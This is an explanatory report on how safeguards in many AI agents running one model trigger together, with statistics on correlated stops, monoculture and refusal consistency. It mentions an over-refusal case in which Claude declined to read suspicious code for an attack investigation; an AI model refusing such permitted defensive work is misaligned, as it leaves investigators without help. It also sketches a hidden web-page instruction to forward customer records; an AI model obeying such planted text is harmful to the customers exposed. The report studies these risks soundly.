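# Correlated triggering of safeguards in fleets of AI agents that run one model

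## Built-in safeguards and what it means for them to act together

Many AI agents that work for different firms run on the same model, so they share the same built-in rules for when to refuse, halt, ask a human or stop spending. Correlated triggering means that these rules act together in many agents more often than they would if the agents were independent. Suppose a large payment service begins to return an error code that none of its customers has seen before. Within minutes, several thousand agents stop work at firms ranging from airlines to two-person web shops, each correctly following its rule against retrying a payment whose outcome is unclear.

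No agent in this invented case malfunctions. The trouble, if there is any, comes from how many of them stop.

### Agents, deployments and fleets

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text, produces the plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to other services. Most of what an outsider would call the agent's judgement comes from the model, which is also the part that unrelated firms share.

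One specification can run as any number of instances, each with its own context (the text of its task so far). The only difference between two instances may be their context.

A deployment is one operator's use of a model, with its own instructions, tools and limits. The operator is the firm that puts the agent to work, and the provider is the company that trains the model and sells access to it. Other firms often stand between them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, traces a chain from the model's developer, through intermediaries who adapt the model, to the firm that finally uses it. The developer doesn't know what people will do with the model, and the user, who does, may never hear of the weaknesses the developer knows about. The study concludes that nobody in the chain has a complete picture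 of the system.

A fleet is all the agents running on one model at a given time, whoever operates them. The agents may never exchange a message, and no manager is responsible for all of them. An operator can watch its own few dozen agents closely and still not know that ten thousand others have just stopped for the same reason.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is a built-in rule that makes an agent refuse, halt, ask a human or stop spending, and its trigger is the condition that sets it off. The rule can be built in at several places, and the place largely determines how many agents share it.

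| Layer | Who controls it | Which agents share it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The provider | The whole fleet |
| Safety classifier | The provider, the operator or an outside vendor | Every agent whose traffic passes through it |
| The program around the model | Whoever wrote the agent software | Every deployment of that software |
| The operator's settings | The operator | One deployment, unless other operators kept the same defaults |
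| Account controls | The provider | One account, or all accounts when the provider acts on everyone |

Training is the least visible of these layers because it leaves no line of code that an operator could inspect or switch off. It is also imprecise. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that training shapes a model's general tendencies, but cannot encode a rule specific to one deployment and does not guarantee what the model will do at run time.

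Partly for that reason, providers and vendors add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful. Some classifiers now look at more than one message at a time. *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, Snowflake's account of its own product, describes a detector that examines an agent's whole sequence of steps and can also use safety signals from OpenAI. OpenAI's assessment can thus contribute to a warning in software that OpenAI does not run, which makes it hard to tell from one provider's customer list how widely its classifier is used.

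The program around the model enforces cruder rules, such as a limit on retries or a checkpoint where the agent must wait for approval. Operators set their own budgets and permissions. At the highest level, the provider can limit or close an account, or withdraw a model from everyone, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The most familiar kind of safeguard is the refusal. For example, a hardware shop's agent might refuse to tell a customer how to build a pipe bomb. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier, and the customer usually cannot tell which.

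A halt condition ends or suspends a task when errors pile up or the work goes on too long. For example, an agent that books couriers gives up after the third failed attempt. A cap on the number of steps is also a halt condition. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on office-style tasks with planted hazards, and fewer than 1% of runs reached its cap of 70 steps. By the usual standard this cap is sensible, because it almost never interferes. But the figure comes from separate test runs, so it doesn't show how many agents would hit the cap on the same morning.

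An agent escalates when it asks a human to decide before it continues. For example, an accounts agent that receives an invoice from a supplier it has never paid might ask the finance manager to approve the transfer. Reid and colleagues recommend such stop-points for consequential actions, but note that they reduce speed and scale.

A spending stop suspends the agent when it reaches a cap on money, calls to other services or tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. For example, an agent that runs a café's online advertisements might stop for the day once it has spent £40. The cap works only if software checks it at the right moment. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the figure to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent closes the deal above the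 new limit because it read its limit only once, at the start.

### What happens to a task that is half done

Suppose an agent arranging a business trip has paid for the flight but not yet booked the hotel. If it refuses to book the hotel, the flight remains paid for, but the agent may still be running and can report what it declined. If a halt condition ends the run, the flight also remains paid for, and there is no record of the remaining steps unless the software saved its progress. If the agent escalates, the task stays open while it waits for a person, and the hotel may fill up in the meantime. A spending stop ends the run wherever the budget runs out, which leaves the agent no tokens to cancel the flight or write a handover note.

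Waiting can make a reviewer's answer out of date as well as harm the task. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on agents that write and release software, describes cases where the plan or the code changes after an agent has reasoned about it, so an approval that was valid when the reviewer gave it becomes stale.

A run that restarts without a record of how far it got may repeat actions, and *Loop Engineering* lists duplicate change requests, repeated releases and conflicting notifications among the results. Two ordinary engineering remedies are a lease, which gives one worker a temporary exclusive claim on a task, and a stable key attached to each action, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. An interrupted task is mostly a nuisance when these are in place, but otherwise someone has to work out by hand what happened.

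That person can often undo the work inside one firm, but this is harder between firms. Once an agent has placed an order, the other side may ship goods or hire subcontractors, and Reid and colleagues observe that the firm that started the transaction cannot then reverse it alone. If an agent commits its principal (the person or firm it acts for) and stops before telling anyone, the contract remains in force.

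### Three reasons why many agents stop together

A mass stop, in which thousands of tasks are no longer moving, can happen in three ways. They look much the same from outside, but it matters a good deal which one happened.

A common signal is an event or input that many agents encounter at about the same time, and each reacts to it without contact with the others. Reid and colleagues call the general pattern "correlated decision-making at scale" and distinguish it from errors that spread from agent to agent. An earlier report by an overlapping team, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), adds that a single hostile prompt or unusual case can set off every agent built on the same model. The report attributes this vulnerability to how people specified the system, and conformity to agents influencing one another.

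In a cascade, some agents' stops cause others to stop. For example, a supplier's agent halts, so a buyer's agent gets no reply to its third message, reaches its own error limit and halts too. A freight agent then has nothing to collect. The agents stop in the order in which they are connected, and cutting those connections would end the cascade but would not affect a common-signal stop. A cascade does not need a shared model and can run through agents from different providers, so long as each depends on the one before.

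Firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely connected them to one another deliberately. Cascades between agents therefore have few paths for now, and a common signal, which needs no such paths, is probably the more frequent cause of joint stops. A common signal can also start a cascade. If thousands of purchasing agents halt over one pricing error, the sellers' agents then respond to the sudden stop.

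The remaining possibility is that shared infrastructure failed and no safeguard acted, as when a provider's servers go down and the agents running on them stop. This is harder to distinguish when the infrastructure is itself part of a safeguard. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare, a large internet-services company, reported intermittent failures in the detection of unsafe topics, a filter it offers to its customers (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026). The effect of such a fault on an agent depends on the software around it. If that software blocks whatever it cannot check, the agent stops and the logs may resemble a wave of refusals. If it lets unchecked traffic through, the agent continues with less protection than its operator thinks it has. Cloudflare did not say in its notice which happened.

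An outage can also be the common signal that triggers safeguards. In the opening example, the payment service had a fault, and the agents stopped because a halt condition applied, even though their model and connection still worked. A triggered safeguard can be distinguished from an ordinary failure by checking whether one of the agent's own safeguard rules stopped it. The distinction matters because engineers can repair a broken server, but if a rule did what its author intended, someone has to decide whether the intention was right.

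Safety engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Primatech's *Understanding Dependent Failures in Process Safety*, a consultancy's note for industrial plants, distinguishes failures that depend on another component's failure from those that share a cause, called *common-cause failures*. The textbook chapter *Common cause failures* notes that the components in such failures are usually identical, which is why installing a spare of the same make may add little protection. A report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines common-cause failures more narrowly as the dependent failures whose causes the analyst's model of the plant does not explicitly include. Similarly, an operator who studies only its own agents may list everything that can go wrong in one deployment and still omit the event that stops the whole fleet.

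*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes common-cause failures as rare events that can seriously affect the availability of a nuclear plant's safety systems. The comparison with agents is limited because the fear in a nuclear plant is that protection will be missing when it is needed. When agents' safeguards trigger together, the protection works but the service is lost.

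### Justified stops, mistaken stops and the question they raise

A false positive occurs when a safeguard acts on a harmless case. In *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, a Russian trade-press report on safety filters that hinder investigations of real attacks, Antipov (2026) describes a case in which Claude refused to read another agent's code. Investigators have to read suspicious code, so the refusal blocked defensive work.

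When one agent wrongly refuses a harmless input, an analyst loses some time. If the same input reaches a fleet, every agent may refuse it at the same time, and a second agent on the same model is a poor backup because it may well refuse too. The average false-positive rate is the same whether the errors fall on a thousand different days or all on one, so it does not show whether agents fail together.

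Joint stops are sometimes correct. If a criminal hides an instruction to forward customer records in a web page, and thousands of agents read it, it is better for all of them to refuse than for only half to. Yet even when each agent is right to stop, many stopping at once can do damage, as happened when driverless taxis waited for human confirmation at dark traffic lights during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

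The case for stopping a single agent is strong. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) draws on ToolEmu, a 2024 simulated test with 36 sets of tools and 144 cases, in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Agents invented missing inputs and went ahead on ambiguous instructions when they should have asked. Those models are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents mishandled a planted fault in about half of the runs that contained one and abandoned the task in no more than 0.5% of runs in any condition. *Loop Engineering* concludes for its own field that uncertainty or missing evidence must stop an agent rather than give it more freedom.

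All of that evidence concerns single agents. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", chiefly because agents interact. Agents in a fleet can also do joint harm without interacting. A rule that is sound for one agent may be harmful when a whole fleet follows it at once, and testing more agents individually will not show whether it is. An older example comes from the stock market in October 1987. Portfolio-insurance programs each followed a prudent rule to protect one fund by selling as prices fell, but they sold together and pushed prices down further.

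## Why copies of one model stop on the same input

The portfolio-insurance programs of 1987 sold at the same time because different people had written similar rules. Agents in a fleet have more in common than those programs did, and their operators can change only some of what they share.

### What the agents share

Training a model produces its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. All the agents in a fleet use the same weights, so two agents that receive identical text calculate the same probabilities for the next word, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. If training has left the model prone to refuse anything that mentions a particular chemical, every copy is prone to do so. An operator that rents the model cannot edit the weights, but it can pay for fine-tuning (further training on its own examples), if the provider sells that, or choose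 another model. Both take effort, and Reid and colleagues observed in 2025 that varying the agents also means giving up the predictability and easier maintenance of a standard model. They described using a single base model for all agents as the status quo.

A shared safety classifier can make agents even more alike than shared weights do. The model picks its words partly at random, whereas a classifier usually calculates one score for a text and blocks it if the score is above a fixed threshold, so the same text gets the same verdict every time. An operator can adjust or replace a classifier it runs itself, but usually has little say over one the provider runs.

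The surrounding program is the easiest thing for an operator to change. If a popular agent program halts by default after three failed calls to another service, and most users keep that setting, those users' agents will all halt at the third failure when the service goes down, whichever model they use. Stock instructions have a similar effect. If thousands of firms copy a template that tells the agent to ask a human about any unfamiliar supplier, their agents will all ask about the same new supplier. Operators can rewrite the instructions or choose another limit, but they may not know that thousands of others kept the default.

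Agents also read the same inputs, such as news reports, web pages, price feeds and error messages. An operator can sometimes subscribe to a different feed or check a second source, but often there is only one. For example, a payment service sends one error code and a regulator publishes one notice. Agents that run on different models share these inputs too.

Two agents at different firms rarely receive exactly the same text, because each reads its own task and instructions along with the common signal. How often they stop together therefore depends on how much this other text, and the random choice of output words, can change each agent's decision.

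### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer has planted the same variety. They proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even without an unexpected shock, whereas the usual view is that it improves decisions in ordinary times and makes them much worse after a shock.

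In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate. The two human evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms buy the vendor's ranking, they get the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

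If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire must take the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own independent ranking, it could take the top candidate on that list. Under a condition that Kleinberg and Raghavan call a preference for the first position, that candidate is better on average than the algorithm's second choice when the two rankings are equally accurate. Under their other condition, a firm does better when the competitor that hires first has a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to remain.

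The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose competitor has bought it is indifferent between buying it and using its own evaluator. At that accuracy, if both firms buy the algorithm, their hires have the same total value as a first hire by a human evaluator plus a second hire by a human evaluator whose competitor used the algorithm. If neither firm bought it, the second firm would face a weaker competitor, so the total would be higher. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, each firm strictly prefers to buy it whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would without it.

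*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss from monoculture in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of monoculture to future work.

The theorem is only loosely relevant to safeguards, because the harm it describes arises when two firms want the same person, and agents that halt are not competing for anything. But the same incentive applies, since each operator has a good reason to choose the best model available and most of the harm from a joint stop falls on others.

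### How to measure whether systems fail the same cases

Kleinberg and Raghavan counted the losses of the firms that make decisions, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people affected by those decisions. They use the term *outcome homogenization* for cases where particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. An applicant whom every employer's software rejects, for example, has suffered a *systemic failure*.

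Their measure compares how often systemic failures occur with how often they would occur if each system failed at its usual rate but independently of the others:

H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 4%, H is 4. An H of 1 means the errors overlap no more than chance would produce.

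The same arithmetic works for agents if we count a wrongly refused request as a failure. Suppose five deployments each wrongly refuse one harmless request in 50. If their errors were independent, all five would refuse the same request about three times in a billion. If they run identical copies that always decide alike, all five refuse it one time in 50, and the ratio H is more than six million. H can become very large when individual errors are rare, so it is best to report it alongside the rate of joint failures.

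Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They first trained several simple models on either the same records or separate samples from the same population. Models trained on the same records generally produced more homogeneous outcomes, although the two groups had nearly the same error rates.

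Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects on how homogeneous the outcomes were. In tests on photographs of faces, models the team trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one, the opposite of what the team had expected. Of the adaptation methods, linear probing gave the most homogeneous outcomes, both in these tests and in the language tests. It leaves the shared model unchanged and trains only a simple final step on top. Most operators of agents change only the instructions, not the weights, so their deployments probably resemble the probed models more than those whose weights the team retrained.

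Commercial products also show this pattern. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) analyzed an audit of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, with three systems for each of three tasks and 11 datasets in all. They recorded the results in a *failure matrix*, which has a row for each case, a column for each system and a 1 wherever that system got that case wrong. A row of 1s is a systemic failure. On every dataset, the three systems were all correct or all wrong on the same case more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

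On one set of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. On another speech dataset, the systems were far more accurate, with error rates between 1.5% and 4.3%. If those errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about one recording in 100,000, but in the audit they were all wrong on about one in 500.

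Some of this overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, reasoning that what is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another, and they themselves easily labelled the sample of faces that all the systems got wrong. In a test on images of skin disease, human dermatologists showed the same problem, with outcomes even more homogeneous than those from the models.

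Improving one system fixed few of the cases that every system got wrong. When a system became more accurate from one year to the next, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both other systems had failed, though such cases made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. If safeguards improve in the same way, average false-positive rates will fall faster than the number of harmless requests that every system refuses.

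### How consistently one model refuses

Those studies compared different systems. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently a single model responds to the same request, with 876 harmful requests and four freely available models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and the seed fixes the random draws. Another model then labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

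Depending on the model, between 72% and 82% of the requests got the same label in all 20 answers. The rest got more than one label, but often with a clear majority. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests met that definition.

| Temperature | Requests with more than one label across five seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9% to 12.0%, depending on the model |
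| 0.3 | 9.9% to 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% to 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% to 23.6% |

At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely next word, so in principle there should be no changes. Larsen attributes the remaining changes to rounding in the processors and to inconsistency in the model that did the labelling. The inconsistent labelling alone accounts for at least nine of the 81 changes in one model's results.

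Most of the unstable requests were about copyrighted material. Of the 112 requests of that type, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. People can disagree about whether reproducing a song lyric does harm, and training may well have given the models a less settled response to such requests than to the others. Requests that contained an obviously alarming word, such as "bomb", tended to get more consistent answers, although the correlation was weak.

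These results come from models much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and every request was designed to be harmful. They therefore provide little direct evidence about harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. A change of label could also mean that the model went from refusing to partially answering, which may not affect whether an agent stops.

Larsen did not reword the requests or compare different operators' instructions, although wording and instructions both vary across a real fleet. There are some hints that wording matters. Requests of several sentences got less consistent answers, and a simple statistical model based on features such as word length and word count could partly predict which requests would be unstable. These findings compare different requests, so they do not show what happens when someone rewords the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language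 Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which changing the prompt or the temperature did not eliminate the sameness of one model's output. Wu's team studied the variety of what models write, such as computer code, and not whether they refuse. It is still unclear how much two copies would differ in what they refuse if one had a bank's instructions and the other a hospital's.

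### Why randomness separates copies only in close cases

A model's *decision boundary* is the line between the inputs it refuses and the inputs it accepts. Random word choice can lead one copy to refuse an input that another accepts when the input lies close to this line, but this rarely happens when the input lies far from it.

To see why, treat the choice between refusing and helping as a single random draw. (In reality it unfolds over many words.) The model gives each option a score, and *m* is the score for refusing minus the score for helping. At temperature *T*, the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities gives:

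probability of refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m/T))

Suppose 10,000 agents read the same web page at a temperature of 1. If *m* is 6, each agent refuses with a probability of about 99.75%, so about 25 of them carry on. If *m* is 0.5, the probability is about 62%, and almost 3,800 carry on. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the number that carry on to about two when *m* is 6, but only to almost 3,300 when *m* is 0.5. At a temperature of 0, all the agents make the same choice in both cases, apart from the rounding effects described above.

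Differences in context have a similar effect. Suppose operators' instructions move *m* up or down by as much as 2. An agent that started with an *m* of 6 still has at least 4 and refuses more than 98% of the time. In the close case, the same shift takes some agents well below zero, so the fleet splits according to each agent's operator instructions.

Larsen's results fit this account, since most requests never changed label and the changes were concentrated among requests that are not clearly harmful or harmless. If the account is right, chance gives little protection against the largest joint stops, because an input that nearly every agent refuses is by definition far from the boundary. Even in a close case, chance only reduces the number of agents that stop, and more than 6,000 of the 10,000 agents in the example still refuse.

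Some mistaken refusals are probably close cases, in which a harmless request looks only slightly harmful. But a model may also refuse to read suspicious code for an investigator as firmly as it would refuse to help with a real attack, and nearly every copy would then make the same mistake.

### How alike different models are

There is evidence that different models also make similar mistakes, though less so than copies of one model do. Identical weights therefore explain less of the problem than they would if only copies failed together.

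Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Among the 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Two models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design, or were both accurate. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection.

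Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The team's measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

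The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy would predict, and it accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that agents use.

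Even so, using one model makes a large difference. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When all the employers used the same model, three-quarters of the applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 employers used models chosen at random, about 20% got none, compared with well under 1% if the employers' choices had been independent. Whether the different models came from one company or several mattered much less.

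### Trading agents that share false news

Wrong answers in a test are only indirect evidence of how agents act. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied whether different models trading in a simulated market make similar trades for reasons other than the price being too high or too low. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, any sensible trader will buy. The team removed this common response statistically and examined what remained of each model's behaviour.

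The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in how far the price was from the true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' remaining behaviour. This correlation was higher for pairs with higher average capability, whether they measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by users' ratings in head-to-head comparisons. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 47% with user ratings. Sharing a provider was not a significant predictor with either measure.

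This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from one company were more alike on both sets of questions, because the effect was small and Kim's team had more than 60,000 pairs in which to detect it. An appendix by Ross and colleagues lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in the experiment came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, far too few to rule out an effect of this size. The 21 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in six of them. The finding on capability is more credible because Goel's and Kim's teams found the same trend with many more models.

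Ross and colleagues then ran a whole market for 100 rounds. The true value of its single asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the rest, called noise traders, bought and sold at random. As language models replaced noise traders, the *tracking error*, which is the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily because the models agreed with one another and were right.

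In the next experiment, every agent received eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary mixed ordinary market opinions, and the models still did better than the noise traders. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. With this commentary, the tracking error in a market made up entirely of language models reached five to seven times that of a market of noise traders alone. After the true value rose, many agents sold when they should have bought. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68%, 54% or 42%, depending on the model.

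Each of these simulated markets contained only one model family, so we cannot infer from the five-to-seven-fold error how a mixture of models would have fared. The team's theory offers a way to think about mixtures by dividing each agent's remaining behaviour into a part shared with agents on the same model, a part shared with everyone in the same environment, and a part of its own. Suppose that the model accounts for half of the variance and the environment for a quarter. Two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.75, and two agents on different models have one of 0.25. Using different models removes the first shared part but not the second, which includes the effect of false news that everyone reads.

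In the simulation, much of that second part arose because the agents all began with similar holdings, so they reached their cash or stock limits at similar times, whichever model they used. Agents with identical spending caps and similar workloads could likewise hit their caps together.

The experiments measure trading, not safeguards. A trader can buy a little more or a little less, whereas a safeguard either stops the agent or does not. A model's tendency to sell on bad news may also be unrelated to its tendency to refuse. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern arises in other domains.

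### When identical agents disagree

Copies of one model do not always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, places AI investors in a standard model of a run on a mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw early or stay. Staying pays if the fund's investments are sound, but becomes less attractive as more of the others withdraw.

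All the language-model investors withdrew when the investments were clearly weak, and all of them stayed when the investments were clearly strong. In between, the theory allows two outcomes, because it is rational to withdraw if everyone else withdraws and to stay if everyone else stays. In these cases, investors with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. Simpler trading programs that learn by trial and error settled on a common rule in the same situation.

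The disagreement arose only in the middle range, where the facts do not settle the answer, which is close to what we would expect from the account of decision boundaries. It arose in a game where each investor has to guess what the others will do, and most safeguards involve no such guess. An agent that refuses to build a weapon, or halts after its third failed payment, does so regardless of how many other agents are stopping.

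The team also gave each investor a slightly different, noisy report on the fund's condition instead of the true figure. This reduced the disagreement among the investors. They converged on a common belief about what the others would do, and they withdrew when their own report fell below roughly the same threshold. Agents whose information differs slightly can therefore still follow the same rule, and they will all withdraw if the news is bad enough to put every report below the threshold.

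## How shared triggers change the number of agents that stop at once

Even if copies of one model stop no more often on average than independent agents, far more of them can stop in the worst hours. How many stop depends on how strongly their stops are correlated and on what causes the correlation. The fleet numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any fleet.

### The spread of the hourly total

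Let *N* be the number of agents in a fleet and *p* the probability that a safeguard stops any one of them in a given hour. Let *S* be the number of agents that stop in that hour. The average of *S* is *Np*, whether or not the stops are independent.

The variance of *S*, its average squared distance from that mean, does depend on how the agents are related. One agent's score has a variance of *p*(1−*p*). Two agents' scores also have a covariance, which is *ρp*(1−*p*). Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores: 0 if the agents stop independently, and 1 if they always stop in the same hours. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs, so:

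Var(S) = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical spread as a number of agents. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% probability of stopping in an hour, the mean is 100 stops an hour at every level of correlation, but the spread varies greatly with the correlation.

| Correlation *ρ* between two agents | Standard deviation of the hourly total |
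|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 | 995 |

With a correlation of 0.1, two particular agents both stop in about 11 hours out of 10,000, compared with one hour if they were independent. Joint stops are still rare for any one pair, but the fleet contains almost 50 million pairs, and the term (*N*−1)*ρ* includes the contribution of every pair. Even a correlation of 0.0001, far too small to notice between two agents, doubles the variance.

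A larger fleet does not make the number of agents that stop at once more predictable if their triggers are correlated. If agents are independent, the standard deviation of that number is 10% of the mean for 10,000 agents and 1% for a million. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about 315% of the mean for both fleet sizes. Ross and colleagues derive the same result for trading agents, where only part of the variance in the agents' average action shrinks as their number grows. For the seven models in their trading test, the part that does not shrink was about half the variance of a single model.

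### A signal that stops 8,000 agents

The number of stopped agents cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around a mean of 100 rules out an even spread. Most hours must have fewer stopped agents than average, and a few must have many more. The formula does not show how many more, so we need a model of where the correlation comes from.

Suppose that a common signal appears in any given hour with probability *q* = 0.001. When it appears, each agent stops with probability *s* = 0.8. In all other hours, each agent stops with probability *r* = 0.0092, for reasons of its own. Overall, an agent then stops with a probability of

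p = qs + (1−q)r = 0.0008 + 0.0092 ≈ 0.01

so the fleet still averages about 100 stops an hour. In an ordinary hour about 92 agents stop, and the total almost always lies between 60 and 125. About once in 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks, the signal appears and about 8,000 agents stop together.

The correlation follows from the same numbers. Once we know whether the signal appeared, the agents in this model are independent, so two agents' scores vary together only because *s* differs from *r*:

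ρ = q(1−q)(s−r)² ÷ [p(1−p)] = 0.000625 ÷ 0.00989 ≈ 0.063

The correlation between agents in this fleet is 0.06, which is low mostly because the signal hour is rare. An analyst who measured it might well conclude that the agents were nearly independent, which is true in 999 hours out of 1,000. The standard deviation of the hourly total is about 250, so the signal hour is more than 30 standard deviations above the mean, and anyone who planned capacity with a bell curve would treat it as impossible.

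### The same correlation with a different worst hour

A correlation of 0.063 does not imply a near-total stop. In another fleet of 10,000 agents, conditions could vary smoothly, so that each hour has its own stop probability, usually close to zero and occasionally 10% or 20%. If those probabilities follow a beta distribution, we can choose its two parameters to match exactly the average and correlation of the common-signal fleet.

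| | Common-signal fleet | Smoothly varying fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops in an hour | about 100 | about 100 |
| Correlation between two agents | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| More than 1,000 agents stop | every six weeks | about three times a week |
| More than 5,000 agents stop | every six weeks | about once a century |

If the number of stopped agents varies smoothly, stops are a frequent nuisance, but operators would soon learn to plan for them. A fleet whose safeguards respond to a common signal is harder to plan for, because it seems steady until most of its agents stop at once.

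Lenders have the same difficulty with loans that default together. *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* compares several ways of modelling correlated defaults and finds that they give almost the same distribution for common outcomes but differ in the tails, which contain the very large losses. In one model in *Graphical models for correlated defaults* (2008), changing one other parameter can make the tail thin or very fat, even with each firm's default probability fixed at 0.5% and the correlation between firms fixed at 0.05.

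Looking at more than two agents at a time does distinguish the two fleets. In *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado study default models through conditional probabilities. The same approach works here if we take a few agents chosen in advance and calculate how likely one of them is to stop in an hour when the others do.

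| Other chosen agents that stopped in the same hour | Common-signal fleet | Smoothly varying fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None considered | 1% | 1% |
| One | 7% | 7% |
| Two | 71% | 13% |
| Three | 80% | 18% |

In both fleets, one agent stopping is weak evidence that others have stopped. In the common-signal fleet, two agents rarely stop in the same hour unless the signal has appeared, so two stops are strong evidence that most of the fleet has stopped. Pairwise correlations alone don't show this.

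### Why testing one agent does not reveal the worst hour

If every stop in these examples is a false positive, a tester who runs one agent for long enough will find a false-positive rate of about 1% an hour, whether the agent belongs to the common-signal fleet, the smoothly varying fleet or a fleet of independent agents. The tester cannot predict from that rate alone how many agents will stop at once. In the worst hour of a year, about 140 agents would stop in the independent fleet and about 8,000 in the common-signal fleet.

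Testing one agent for longer makes the estimate of *p* more precise but does not solve this problem. About 8% of the agent's stops in the common-signal fleet occur in signal hours, and they can't be distinguished from its other stops using data from one deployment.

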